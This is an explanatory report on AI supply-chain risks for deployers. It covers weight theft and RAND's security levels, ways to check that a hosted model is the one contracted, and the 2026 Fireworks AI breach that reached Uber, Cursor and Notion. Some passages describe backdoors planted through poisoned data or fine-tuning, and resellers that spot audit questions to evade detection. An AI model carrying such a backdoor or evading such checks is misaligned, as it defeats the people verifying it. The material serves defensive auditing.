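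The third route is through data that the model has learned. Models memorise some of their training text, and Zhou and colleagues cite attacks that recovered training data from commercial models using only the interface. Someone with the weights should find this at least as easy. The retailer's data is at risk only if the provider trained a model on it, which ordinary use does not involve unless the provider later trains on the prompts. If the retailer fine-tuned a model through the provider's service, the provider probably holds the result as an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that adapts the main model for one customer. Whether a thief would also get the adapter depends on where the provider stores it, which the retailer can ask. The retailer can also remove names and addresses from its old conversations before uploading them, which protects customers even if the provider's security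 fails.

Changes to the service are the best-documented way that a theft at the provider could affect a deployer, although the known changes were responses to extraction, distillation and misuse, not to stolen weights. OpenAI restricted interface features after the 2024 extraction. To hinder distillation, Anthropic now has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that its Fable 5 model writes between uses of tools. If the retailer kept that text to record why the assistant paid a refund, much of the record would be the smaller model's paraphrase. Anthropic is also moving towards storing data from its most capable models for 30 days, to detect attacks spread over many requests. A retailer that has told its customers that the provider stores nothing would then have to correct that statement or use a different model.

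A provider might withdraw a model altogether after a theft, though this is an inference. The retailer can prepare for a withdrawal as it would for any long outage, by testing a second model or keeping staff who can process refunds by hand.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report defines *security levels* (SLs) that can be used to describe how well a provider protects its weights. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that a system should be able to withstand.

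| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets indiscriminately |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

To define the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. In general, a defence against a method belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a provider aiming for SL3 could leave out the defences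 against them.

The upper levels are less certain because the experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states, and RAND warns that many state operations never become public. Even SL5 does not guarantee protection against the most capable states. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026 to turn the top level into detailed requirements, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" them.

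The levels are useful to a deployer because each is defined by the type of attacker it protects against. If the provider states "SL3, assessed by an outside firm in March", the retailer can tell that the protections cover criminal groups but not foreign intelligence services. It couldn't learn this from "Weights are encrypted".

### What providers say about their own security

Few AI developers disclose how secure they are. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could therefore only estimate their security.

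Anthropic says in its August 2026 Risk Report that its protections cover criminal hackers, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that exploit several unknown software flaws in combination. It adds that no leading developer can yet withstand such attackers. If so, changing provider would not protect the retailer against them. The register should list theft by a state as uncovered and cite Anthropic's statement as evidence.

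Anthropic calls its current protection ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a term from its own safety policy. RAND's similarly named SL3 covers insiders, but ASL-3 excludes sophisticated insiders. A register should therefore quote the provider's label and the attackers the provider named, without converting one scale into the other.

The report lists ten controls on access to the weights. One requires two people to approve access, and another limits how fast data can leave the network. The speed limit works because the files are large. At 100 megabits per second, a terabyte takes about 22 hours to copy, which gives the security team time to notice. However, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and, as ai.rud.is points out, does not say which six. The retailer can record all ten as the provider's claims, but it has no grounds to treat any particular one as fully effective.

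Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, because blocking distillation and checking customers more strictly makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that weight security is still at ASL-3 and quotes the company's plan for ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers. That plan belongs in a risk register only as a future measure.

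European law requires providers of the most capable models to secure them, but this requirement doesn't show how well they do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the commitments in twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The median was 21% in the category that includes protection against model theft and safeguards against misuse.

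These scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues say that actual practice may differ. A company with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly, so the retailer cannot use the scores to judge how likely a theft is. It does have reason to read the policy's wording closely, since most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, so the retailer could ask who checks that the company follows its own policy.

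### When "not applicable" is correct, and when the deployer is the target

If the retailer uses an open-weight model exactly as the developer published it, the entry for theft of the weights should be "not applicable", with a reason such as "the developer has published these weights". RAND leaves such models out of its study because securing one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. The entry should also point to a separate entry for attacks prepared offline, which need no theft when the weights are public. The retailer must still protect its copy against tampering, which could change the assistant's behaviour.

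The entry should read "provider-inherited", not "not applicable", for a closed model that the retailer reaches over a network. "Not applicable" is also wrong if a host has fine-tuned an open-weight model and rents out the result, because the host's weights differ from the published ones.

When the retailer fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own data and stores the result, it becomes a target itself, and theft becomes a deployer-controlled risk. The new weights may contain fragments of customers' conversations, and a thief could use them to rehearse fraud against the retailer's assistant. Several methods on RAND's list apply to a small company as much as to a developer, including exposed passwords, forgotten copies on less secure machines, and suppliers with access. A limit on outgoing data may not help much, since a 100-megabyte adapter would take eight seconds to transfer over the connection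 that needs 22 hours for a terabyte. The retailer would do better to keep few copies, restrict who can read them and delete old versions.

Some banks, hospitals and government agencies run a provider's closed model in an environment they control, which Zhou and colleagues call private deployment. The deployer then guards the provider's weights, and a break-in at the deployer could expose the provider and its other customers. Even though the deployer did not train the model, its register needs an entry for theft of the weights that lists the deployer's own controls.

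## What a customer can check about a hosted model

When the retailer's refund assistant sends a message to a hosted model, the request names a model, but the reply doesn't prove which model wrote it. A host could use a cheaper model, or a compressed copy of the right one, and still charge full price. This affects security as well as cost, because the retailer's test results, even from 3,000 messages, apply only to the model it tested.

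### A review of 120 studies

The November 2026 review by Zhou and colleagues at Peking University is the broadest account of what customers can check. They kept 91 studies from the 2,316 records their database searches returned, and found 29 more by following citations and running targeted searches. Of the 120 studies, 52 mainly describe attacks, 18 are measurements or benchmarks, and 50 propose defences.

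The review identifies five *trust boundaries*, places where data or instructions pass between parties that cannot simply trust each other:

- between the customer and the model's public interface
- between customers whose requests share the same machines
- within the prompt, between the application builder's instructions, the user's message and outside content such as web pages
- between the customer and the provider or reseller
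- between the provider and its suppliers of data and software.

Poisoned training data crosses the last of these boundaries. Model substitution happens at the boundary between customer and provider, which most researchers ignore because they assume the provider is honest.

Customers can deploy only 20 of the 50 defences without the provider's help. About half of these filter inputs and outputs or restrict what an agent can do. One author classified all the studies and a second checked a sample of 30. They agreed less often about who could deploy a defence than about most other questions, so the figure of 20 depends partly on judgement.

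Only six of the 20 measures protect customers against the provider itself. Five disguise or hold back sensitive parts of a prompt before it leaves the customer's systems. The sixth, *model equality testing*, checks whether the service behaves like the model the provider claims to run.

### Service integrity

*Service integrity* means that the model served and the usage billed match the contract. Because a model's answers vary at random, the comparison has to cover the probabilities of all its possible answers. For every request, these probabilities must be nearly the same as the contracted model's. The bill must also equal the published price of the tokens that the service really used. Zhou and colleagues write the two conditions as follows:

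For every *x* in 𝒳: *D*(*S*(*x*), *M*∗(*x*)) ≤ *ε* and *c*(*S*, *x*) = *π*(*τ*ₛ(*x*))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* and 𝒳 | One request, and the set of requests under consideration |
| *M*∗(*x*) | The probabilities of the contracted model's possible answers to *x* |
| *S*(*x*) | The same probabilities for whatever the provider actually runs |
| *D* | The contract's measure of distance between two sets of probabilities |
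| *ε* | The largest distance allowed, to leave room for harmless differences between machines |
| *τ*ₛ(*x*) | The number of tokens the service really uses on *x* |
| *π* | The published price for a given number of tokens |
| *c*(*S*, *x*) | The amount the provider bills |

An "answer" here includes hidden reasoning, which is text that some models produce before the visible answer and providers bill for without showing. It is often more than ten times as long as the visible answer. A provider breaks the first condition if it makes the model generate needless reasoning, even if it counts the tokens honestly, and breaks the second if it bills for 1,000 tokens when the model used 600. The customer cannot detect either violation by reading individual answers.

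The definition also excludes hidden code in the model's files, but not backdoors in the model itself. If the developer's original model has a backdoor, a host that serves that model faithfully still meets both conditions.

### How model equality testing works

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the first condition into a statistical test that a customer can run without the provider's help. It has four steps:

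1. **Sample the service.** The tester chooses some prompts, such as 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, and asks the hosted model to continue each one about ten times.
2. **Sample the reference weights.** The tester runs the developer's published weights with the same prompts and settings.
3. **Compare the two sets.** For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same character. The distance is the average count within the service's answers, plus the average within the reference answers, minus twice the average between the two sets.
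4. **Allow for chance.** The tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the service probably differs from the reference.

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average. If two answers from different sets also match at 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from different sets match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, and the shuffling shows whether a distance of 6 could easily arise by chance.

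In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered open-weight models, for example by storing the weights with fewer digits (*quantisation*) or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test's median chance of detecting an alteration, called its *power*, was 77.4%. It always detected a swap for a different model, except within the Llama family, where it told the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 apart 75% of the time.

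The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It might therefore expose a host that carelessly fine-tuned a backdoor into a model. A more careful attacker could try to leave ordinary answers unchanged, and the test prompts would be unlikely to contain the backdoor's trigger.

### Audits from 2024 to 2026

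In mid-2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 *endpoints*, each one company's service for one model. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which served four Llama models. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. The test's false-alarm rate was 1%, so fewer than one of the 11 would be expected by chance. Some endpoints differed from the published weights as much as a completely different model would.

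The test does not show the cause of a difference, which could be quantisation, a watermark or a software fault as well as a substitute model. The audit is also more than two years old, so a deployer should not use it to judge a host today.

A larger audit from October 2026 used a simpler method. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" and recorded how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, Parikh found which of these models was most likely to have given its answers. With forty answers, this method picked the right model 92.5% of the time.

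Parikh then tested 96 endpoints that served 13 open-weight models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. The audit cost $7.20. It found that 92 endpoints matched the advertised model. One of the other four was consistent with the advertised model running with reasoning switched off. Two remained unexplained, including Mistral's own service for one of its models.

The last endpoint offered Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, but apparently served Google's Gemma 4. Judged by the endpoint's one-word answers, Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates, and in two of three replies the model called itself Gemma 4. The host billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, as Gemma 4's hosts did, while Maverick's other hosts billed 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. By 20 October, OpenRouter no longer listed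 the endpoint.

On the day of the audit, Parikh also sent ten requests for Maverick without choosing a host. Four came back with token counts that matched the suspect endpoint's. A retailer that uses such a marketplace should therefore name the host in its requests and turn off automatic switching.

The two audits measured different things, so the drop from 11 of 31 to 4 of 96 is not evidence that hosts have become more honest. Model equality testing checks for any difference from the reference, while Parikh's method checks whether answers fit another model better. When Parikh compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, 22 of the 96 differed. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model, and attributed the differences to quantisation and low-level software.

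Harmless settings can also cause a difference. According to Parikh, *AgentProv* (2026) found in experiments that when a host added hidden instructions to the prompt, model equality testing wrongly rejected models that had not been substituted 67% of the time. A tester can raise the threshold to allow for such settings, but the test may then miss real substitutions.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, measured this trade-off for hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model. With a threshold that allowed for honest variation, model equality testing never detected a host that diverted 10% of 200 requests. The company's own method uses the claimed model's weights to score how surprising each answer is. An unusual setting shifts all the scores together, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. This method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of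 the time in 13 of 16 experiments, but in one experiment it never detected the substitute, an earlier version of the same model. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits of any honest host.

### Why closed models are harder to identify

Model equality testing and the TokenRhythm method both require the claimed model's weights. Developers do not publish the weights of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, so a customer has no independent copy to sample for comparison.

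The customer can still compare the service's current outputs with samples it collected earlier. This can reveal a change, such as an unannounced update, and the customer would then know to repeat its tests. But the comparison can't reveal that the developer served a different model from the start, because the earlier samples would have come from that model too. Parikh's profiles of closed models have the same weakness, because they come from the hosted services.

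Customers of resellers are in a better position because they can compare the reseller's model with the developer's official service. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly asked models to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours and compared how often each choice came up. An audit took 250 requests to the reseller and cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced. They warn that a reseller could recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A customer could make this harder by mixing its own test questions with ordinary traffic.

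*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three unofficial resellers that sell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identity test. Two advertised as GPT-5 gave answers closer to those of a small open-weight model. Accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% for the models that all three resellers advertised as Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 84% on Google's official service. The study excluded official cloud distributors and marketplaces that disclose their sources, so its failure rate does not apply to them. A reseller that passes such a test could still switch models the next day.

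### Checking the bill

Comparing answers in these ways cannot verify the number of tokens billed. To check input tokens, a customer can send the same prompt to several hosts that offer the same model and compare the counts they bill, as Parikh did. A higher count suggests that a host has added text to the prompt or that it runs a different model, as with the suspected Gemma 4 endpoint.

A high input token count can have an innocent explanation, but the customer may not be able to confirm it. A one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. The extra text was the same in every request, but Parikh could not read it or tell whether the developer or OpenRouter had added it. A low count does not prove that nobody added text, because five models gave the current date although their bills included no extra tokens.

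The provider's count of hidden reasoning is even harder to check, because the customer cannot see the text. Zhou and colleagues describe CoIn, a system that lets an outsider check the count, but the provider has to install it.

### Hardware attestation

*Hardware attestation* gives a customer signed evidence about the software running on someone else's machine. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the host's administrators cannot read. When software loads, the hardware computes a *hash* of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The hardware signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with a published value. If both checks pass, it sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the protected environment can read it.

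If the hash covers the weights, attestation can let customers confirm that every request goes to a model with that hash, which statistical tests cannot do for a closed model. The developer can publish the hash without revealing the weights, but customers still have to trust the developer's statement that the hash belongs to the model in the contract.

The hardware manufacturer, the host and the developer all have to cooperate. Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer cannot switch on the protected environment or verify its attestation unless the provider allows it. The protection slows most requests by less than 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Apple already offers attestation for its Private Cloud Compute service and publishes the software images for outsiders to compare.

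Attestation does not prove that a hosted model is secure. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected environments, for example by measuring how long operations take. The attested software may also contain bugs. A backdoored model still has a valid hash, so attestation can confirm which model the retailer is using without showing that an attacker poisoned it.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are far too slow for a refund assistant. zkLLM, for example, takes up to 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. In TOPLOC, a faster system, the provider commits to a compact record of the model's intermediate calculations, which a verifier can check. A customer can't use either system without the provider's cooperation.

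### Signed claims about training

A developer can also sign a record of how it made a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a record that lists the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, the settings and the hardware. The record includes the hash of the finished model file, so nobody can pass the record off as describing another file. Before an organisation uses a model, an automated gate checks the signature, scans the files for malicious code and decides whether to allow, quarantine or block the model. The paper describes a design and a plan for testing it but reports no results.

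A retailer that downloads an open-weight model can compute the file's hash itself and compare it with the hash in a signed record. The customer of a hosted model has no file to check, so it would also need hardware attestation to show that the running model's hash matches the one in the record. Tan and colleagues do not assume that trustworthy records will always be available, and their gate quarantines a model when the evidence is insufficient.

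A valid signature proves who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true or complete. A developer could leave out a dataset, or describe its training honestly without knowing that the data was poisoned. If a web crawl included 250 poisoned documents, the record would list the crawl as an ordinary dataset with a valid hash. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors.

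A signed record becomes more useful if researchers discover that a particular version of a dataset was poisoned, because the retailer can then check whether the developer used that version to train the model behind the refund assistant. Until then, the retailer can cite the record as evidence of the model's origin, but not as evidence that the model is free of backdoors.

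## The Fireworks AI breach of October 2026

Fireworks AI is a hosting company that runs and trains open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. Attackers broke into it twice in October 2026. Three of its customers later traced their own security incidents to Fireworks: the ride-hailing company Uber, the code-editor maker Cursor and the note-taking service Notion. None of them could have prevented the break-ins, but what each lost depended partly on the data and access it had given Fireworks.

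### What happened at Fireworks

On 6 October, Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) links each later step to a company's own notice. In some customers' evaluation jobs, the intruder reached the *environment variables*, which are settings where software often keeps passwords and API keys. In its first bulletin, on 9 October, Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets or prompts.

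A month later, in an update on 9 November, Fireworks said the attacker had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, datasets and incomplete model weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed a second breach. On 23 October, attackers hit a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used that access to run their own program on the machines, which exposed more customer data. An unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) said the second breach involved tens of thousands of files. A customer that had cited the first bulletin in its risk register as evidence that its datasets were safe would have had to correct the entry.

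Fireworks blames a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a trade known as *LLMjacking*. The buyers run up large bills on the victim's account. The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 developer platforms that reported incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Wiz found no flaw common to the incidents and too little evidence to blame them all on a single group.

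### Uber's alerts

Uber had set up cloud storage specifically for Fireworks' work, and Fireworks held credentials for it. On 7 October, the day after Fireworks discovered the intrusion, the attacker used those credentials to take images of drivers' licences, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber notified 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

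Uber's own account supports the reports that its alerts did not fire. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* quotes the notice that Uber's lawyers filed with Iowa's attorney general. According to the notice, Uber had switched on alerts for the storage, but the attacker had valid credentials and used data connections opened by the break-in at Fireworks, so "no alerts were triggered". The attacker's activity probably looked like Fireworks' normal access. An alert for unusually large downloads might have worked, unless Fireworks regularly copied that many files.

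Uber's notices leave some doubt about who ran the storage. In its Iowa notice, Uber said its own Cloud Security team oversaw it. Gil reports in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup* that Uber wrote in its California notice that the hackers had accessed its account with the provider. The Iowa notice is more specific about who managed the storage. If it is right, Uber decided what the credentials could open and what would set off an alert, even though the attacker stole them from Fireworks.

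### How a Fireworks key led to a tampered extension at Cursor

Cursor's editor includes AI agents that write and change code. The company was already hosting its own models on Fireworks in May 2025, as Willison (2025) noted from its list of suppliers. Cursor shared data with Fireworks through an online folder and had given Fireworks a read-only key to it. The attacker got this key from Fireworks and copied the folder's contents, which were records of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode.

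Some of the records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes what the attacker did with them:

1. The attacker used credentials from the session records to enter online tools that Cursor's staff used. These held archived code, some customer-support data and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
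2. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place an altered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding extension, on the server that supplied Cursor's extension marketplace.
3. For about 11 hours, Cursor's marketplace offered the altered copy as a normal update. At most 5,000 users received it.

The credentials in the session records led to the tampered extension indirectly, through a step that David's summary omits. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying that the credential used on the marketplace came from "the exposed data from our internal system". Cursor could therefore have stopped the attack at two points, by removing secrets from the session records or by keeping a credential with publishing rights out of the internal system's data.

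The altered extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to each developer's computer. It also sent back the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys. Cursor said the remote access would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the security firm Phorion found the altered version on Open VSX, a public extension library. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports that Cursor's later investigation found Open VSX was not compromised.

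Cursor detected the intruder through its own monitoring. It revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials, but the attacker already had a credential for publishing extensions. Cursor warned users about the extension on 30 October. *Cursor victime d'une cyberattaque* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports that Cursor traced the attack to Fireworks in a statement on 13 November.

### Notion's transcripts and the promise not to keep them

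Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product. Fireworks also classified users' chats with Notion's AI assistant to support Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use the assistant. The attackers obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026).

Most of the transcripts did not identify the writer or the workspace, and they left out the results of any tools the assistant had used. But they contained everything people had typed, which could include passwords or confidential documents. Notion found keys to its own service in some messages and revoked them on 11 November.

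Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain Notion's data. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) notes that Notion's notice does not explain why the transcripts were stored. They may have taken a different route from ordinary requests. Fireworks says that its model-running service keeps no data by default, and that it found no sign of access to prompts or answers there. But *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks also accepted uploaded datasets for training and for large batches of requests, and that it suspended self-service uploads and downloads after the breach. If Notion uploaded its chats as a file to be classified in bulk, the default may not have covered them. This is an inference, and it would not explain why the chats were stored despite the contract. Either way, a risk register that listed "zero data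 retention" as a control would have wrongly shown this risk as covered.

Notion also learned the extent of the theft slowly. On 2 November, Fireworks told it about a small set of files that seemed to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its files there on 3 November, while it still believed that no customer data was involved. Fireworks warned on 6 November that the attackers might have reached real customer data, and confirmed on 8 November that they had.

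| | Uber | Cursor | Notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the attacker | Fireworks | Cursor (Phorion also found the extension) | Fireworks |
| When the attacker took the data | 7 October | Not reported | Not reported |
| When Fireworks told the company | 9 October | Not reported | 2 November |
| When the company cut Fireworks off | 9 October | Not reported | 3 November |
| When the company told its users | 10 November | 30 October, about the extension | From 9 November |

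Uber established on 13 October that the attacker had taken drivers' personal information, but its letters to the drivers are dated four weeks later, a delay Fireworks had no control over.

### What the public record does not settle

Fireworks has not said how the attackers first obtained its internal credentials, so customers cannot tell whether it has fixed the original weakness. Whittaker reports in *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers' license information in data breach* that Fireworks also did not answer questions about the incident from the news site TechCrunch.

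David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. Cursor's key could have been among the secrets that the attacker found on or before 6 October, but there is no mention of this in the available accounts. The timing of Fireworks' warning to Notion suggests that the transcripts were taken in the second break-in, on 24 October. In that case, Notion could have avoided the loss by leaving Fireworks after the public bulletin of 9 October. Few companies would have done so, because Fireworks was then saying that it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets.

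How much harm will result is also unclear. Uber said it had found no misuse of the licence data, but criminals can use such data months later, and victims may not know how they got it. At most 5,000 Cursor users received the altered extension, but that figure doesn't measure how many computers the attacker entered.

Nearly all of these details come from the four companies, and the customers have an interest in emphasizing Fireworks' role. Their admissions about their own systems are probably more reliable, since they had little to gain from making them. Uber, for example, did not need to disclose that its alerts had failed.

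### What the customers controlled

Only Fireworks could protect its internal credentials and research machines, choose the cloud company that hosted them, and keep its data retention promise. Its customers controlled what a stolen key could access, which data they sent, whether that data contained secrets, and how quickly they could cut Fireworks off.

Uber and Cursor had both sensibly limited what their keys could do. Fireworks' credentials opened only the storage that Uber had built for it. Cursor's key was read-only, so the attacker could not tamper with the session records but could still find the credentials inside them. David also recommends restricting a supplier's keys to particular networks, so that a thief cannot use them from elsewhere. This might not have helped Uber, because its description of the attack suggests that the thief came through Fireworks' own systems, which such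 a restriction would have allowed.

Which data the companies shared probably mattered more. Notion's transcripts were less harmful because most carried no names, whereas Uber's storage held images of identity documents. Fireworks may have needed those images for its work, but Uber could have limited how many it stored there at once. Cursor's folder still held records from 2025 in the autumn of 2026. The companies could have reduced what the attacker could take by deleting files once Fireworks had finished with them, which would have required no effort from Fireworks.

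The secrets in Cursor's records affected fewer than 0.01% of its customers, which would look negligible in a risk assessment, but the attacker needed only a few that worked. Software can find and remove text that looks like a password or key before a file leaves the company. It will miss some, so the company also needs to be able to replace its credentials quickly.

How much it helps to cut off a supplier quickly depends on what the attacker has taken. Uber disconnected Fireworks on the day it heard of the breach, but the attacker had taken the licence images two days earlier. Speed helps more with stolen API keys. Wiz traced two keys stolen through one of the affected platforms and found that someone had tested each within 30 minutes. Heavy use of one key began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and the other appeared in an apparent resale operation after seven days.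 Revoking the keys within a day would have prevented nearly all of that use, which Wiz valued at more than $100,000 for the two cases.

### Two register lines instead of one

Many companies would have recorded this risk in a single line, "Vendor breach: provider's responsibility". That line correctly identifies the party that could have prevented the break-in, but it would not have prompted anyone at Cursor to ask why year-old session records were still in the folder, or anyone at Uber to test whether its alerts could detect a thief with Fireworks' credentials.

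Suppose the retailer's refund assistant runs on a host like Fireworks, and the retailer also sends the host old customer conversations to classify. Its register should have separate lines for the break-in and for how far the damage can spread:

| Risk | Type and owner | Controls and evidence | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker breaks into the host | Provider-inherited. The host must prevent it, and the retailer's security manager requests evidence. | The host's audit reports and incident bulletins, recorded as the host's claims | Probability unknown |
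| An attacker at the host uses the retailer's keys or data | Deployer-controlled. The retailer's head of engineering owns it. | The host's key reads one folder. Software removes names and secrets before upload and deletes files after each job. Staff have practised revoking the key, with the date and time taken on record. | The attacker can copy whatever is in the folder before anyone revokes the key, including secrets the software missed |

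The retailer can test every control in the second line without the host's help. It can try to open another folder with the host's key, or put a fake password in a conversation and check whether the software removes it before upload.

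## How cloud security records controls inherited from a supplier

Businesses depended on their suppliers' security long before they began renting AI models. A company that stores its files with a cloud service relies on that service's guards, administrators and software, but usually cannot test them. The US National Security Agency's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024) advises such customers to consider assessments by outside firms. Auditors and the US government have developed standard ways to record what those assessments cover and what the customer still has to do. AI risk documents borrow much of the vocabulary used in these records.

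### Common, system-specific and hybrid controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards, or controls, grouped into 20 families such as access control and incident response. US federal agencies must use it, and many other organisations choose to. Each control has a code, such as AC-6 for least privilege, the rule that people and programs get only the access they need.

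NIST distinguishes controls by who runs them. Someone other than the system's owner implements, assesses and monitors a *common control*, and the system *inherits* its protection. The guards at a data centre, for example, are a common control for every customer with data there. The owner is responsible for a *system-specific control*, such as the cap on what the retailer's assistant can refund. A *hybrid control* has an inherited part and a part the owner must supply. When the retailer's software connects to a hosted model, for example, the host checks the API key and the retailer has to keep the key secret.

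Inheriting controls saves work, but NIST warns that a common control can become a single point of failure, and that hybrid controls create risk when nobody is sure who runs which part. It also warns customers not to assume that a supplier's control meets their needs because the control code matches. Many controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. AU-4, for instance, requires enough storage for audit logs, but the organisation decides how long to keep them. A host that keeps logs for 30 days and a retailer that needs them for a year could both truthfully record AU-4 as implemented.

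### Following one control through a FedRAMP matrix

FedRAMP, a US government programme, vets cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. In its older process, the provider fills in a workbook of about 400 rows, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals. Each row gives a control's status and whether the provider or the customer supplies it. A *customer responsibility matrix* sets out the customer's share.

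Esri, a mapping-software company, publishes the matrix for its ArcGIS Online service. One row concerns IA-2(1), which requires *multi-factor authentication* for administrators, meaning a second proof of identity in addition to a password. Esri's service accepts logins from the agency's own login system, and the agency must make that system demand the second factor. The agency therefore has to write most of the entry itself:

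| Part of IA-2(1) | Who does it | What the agency should record |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting logins from the agency's system | Esri | "Inherited", with the date and scope of Esri's assessment |
| Demanding a second factor | Agency | The login system, the accounts covered and the setting that enforces the rule |
| Testing the rule | Agency | Who tried to log in without a second factor, when, and what happened |

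FedRAMP requires agencies to implement, document and test the controls assigned to them. If an agency using Esri's cloud service wrote only "Esri is FedRAMP authorised" in its security plan, the plan might look complete even if the agency's administrators were logging in with passwords alone.

Other rows divide responsibility in the same way. For incident handling, Esri tells government customers to subscribe to its news feeds, which helps only if someone reads them. Another row leaves the agency to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider can supply evidence for that decision but cannot make it for the customer.

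The customer's share of the security work also depends on how it uses the service. On Cloud.gov, a hosting platform run by the US government, a customer that uses the standard software environment leaves most patching to the platform. According to the *Cloud.gov Shared Responsibility Model*, a customer that brings its own *container*, a package holding an application and the software it needs, must also update the operating-system software inside it. Similarly, a deployer that moves from a hosted model to an open-weight model on its own servers takes on extra work.

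FedRAMP allows a provider to claim a control as inherited only from a service it has authorised. If the provider builds on any other service, it remains fully responsible for the control, even if another company does the work. This prevents providers further down the supply chain from recording an unassessed promise as an inherited control.

FedRAMP is replacing the process behind these matrices. Its new rules took effect in July 2026 for new certifications under a faster scheme, 20x, and will apply to existing certifications from January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, says providers must report quarterly and give notice of some incidents within 15 minutes. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* adds that short statements will replace long narrative documentation. Customers will get more recent evidence but will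 still need to check what it covers.

### How to read a SOC 2 report

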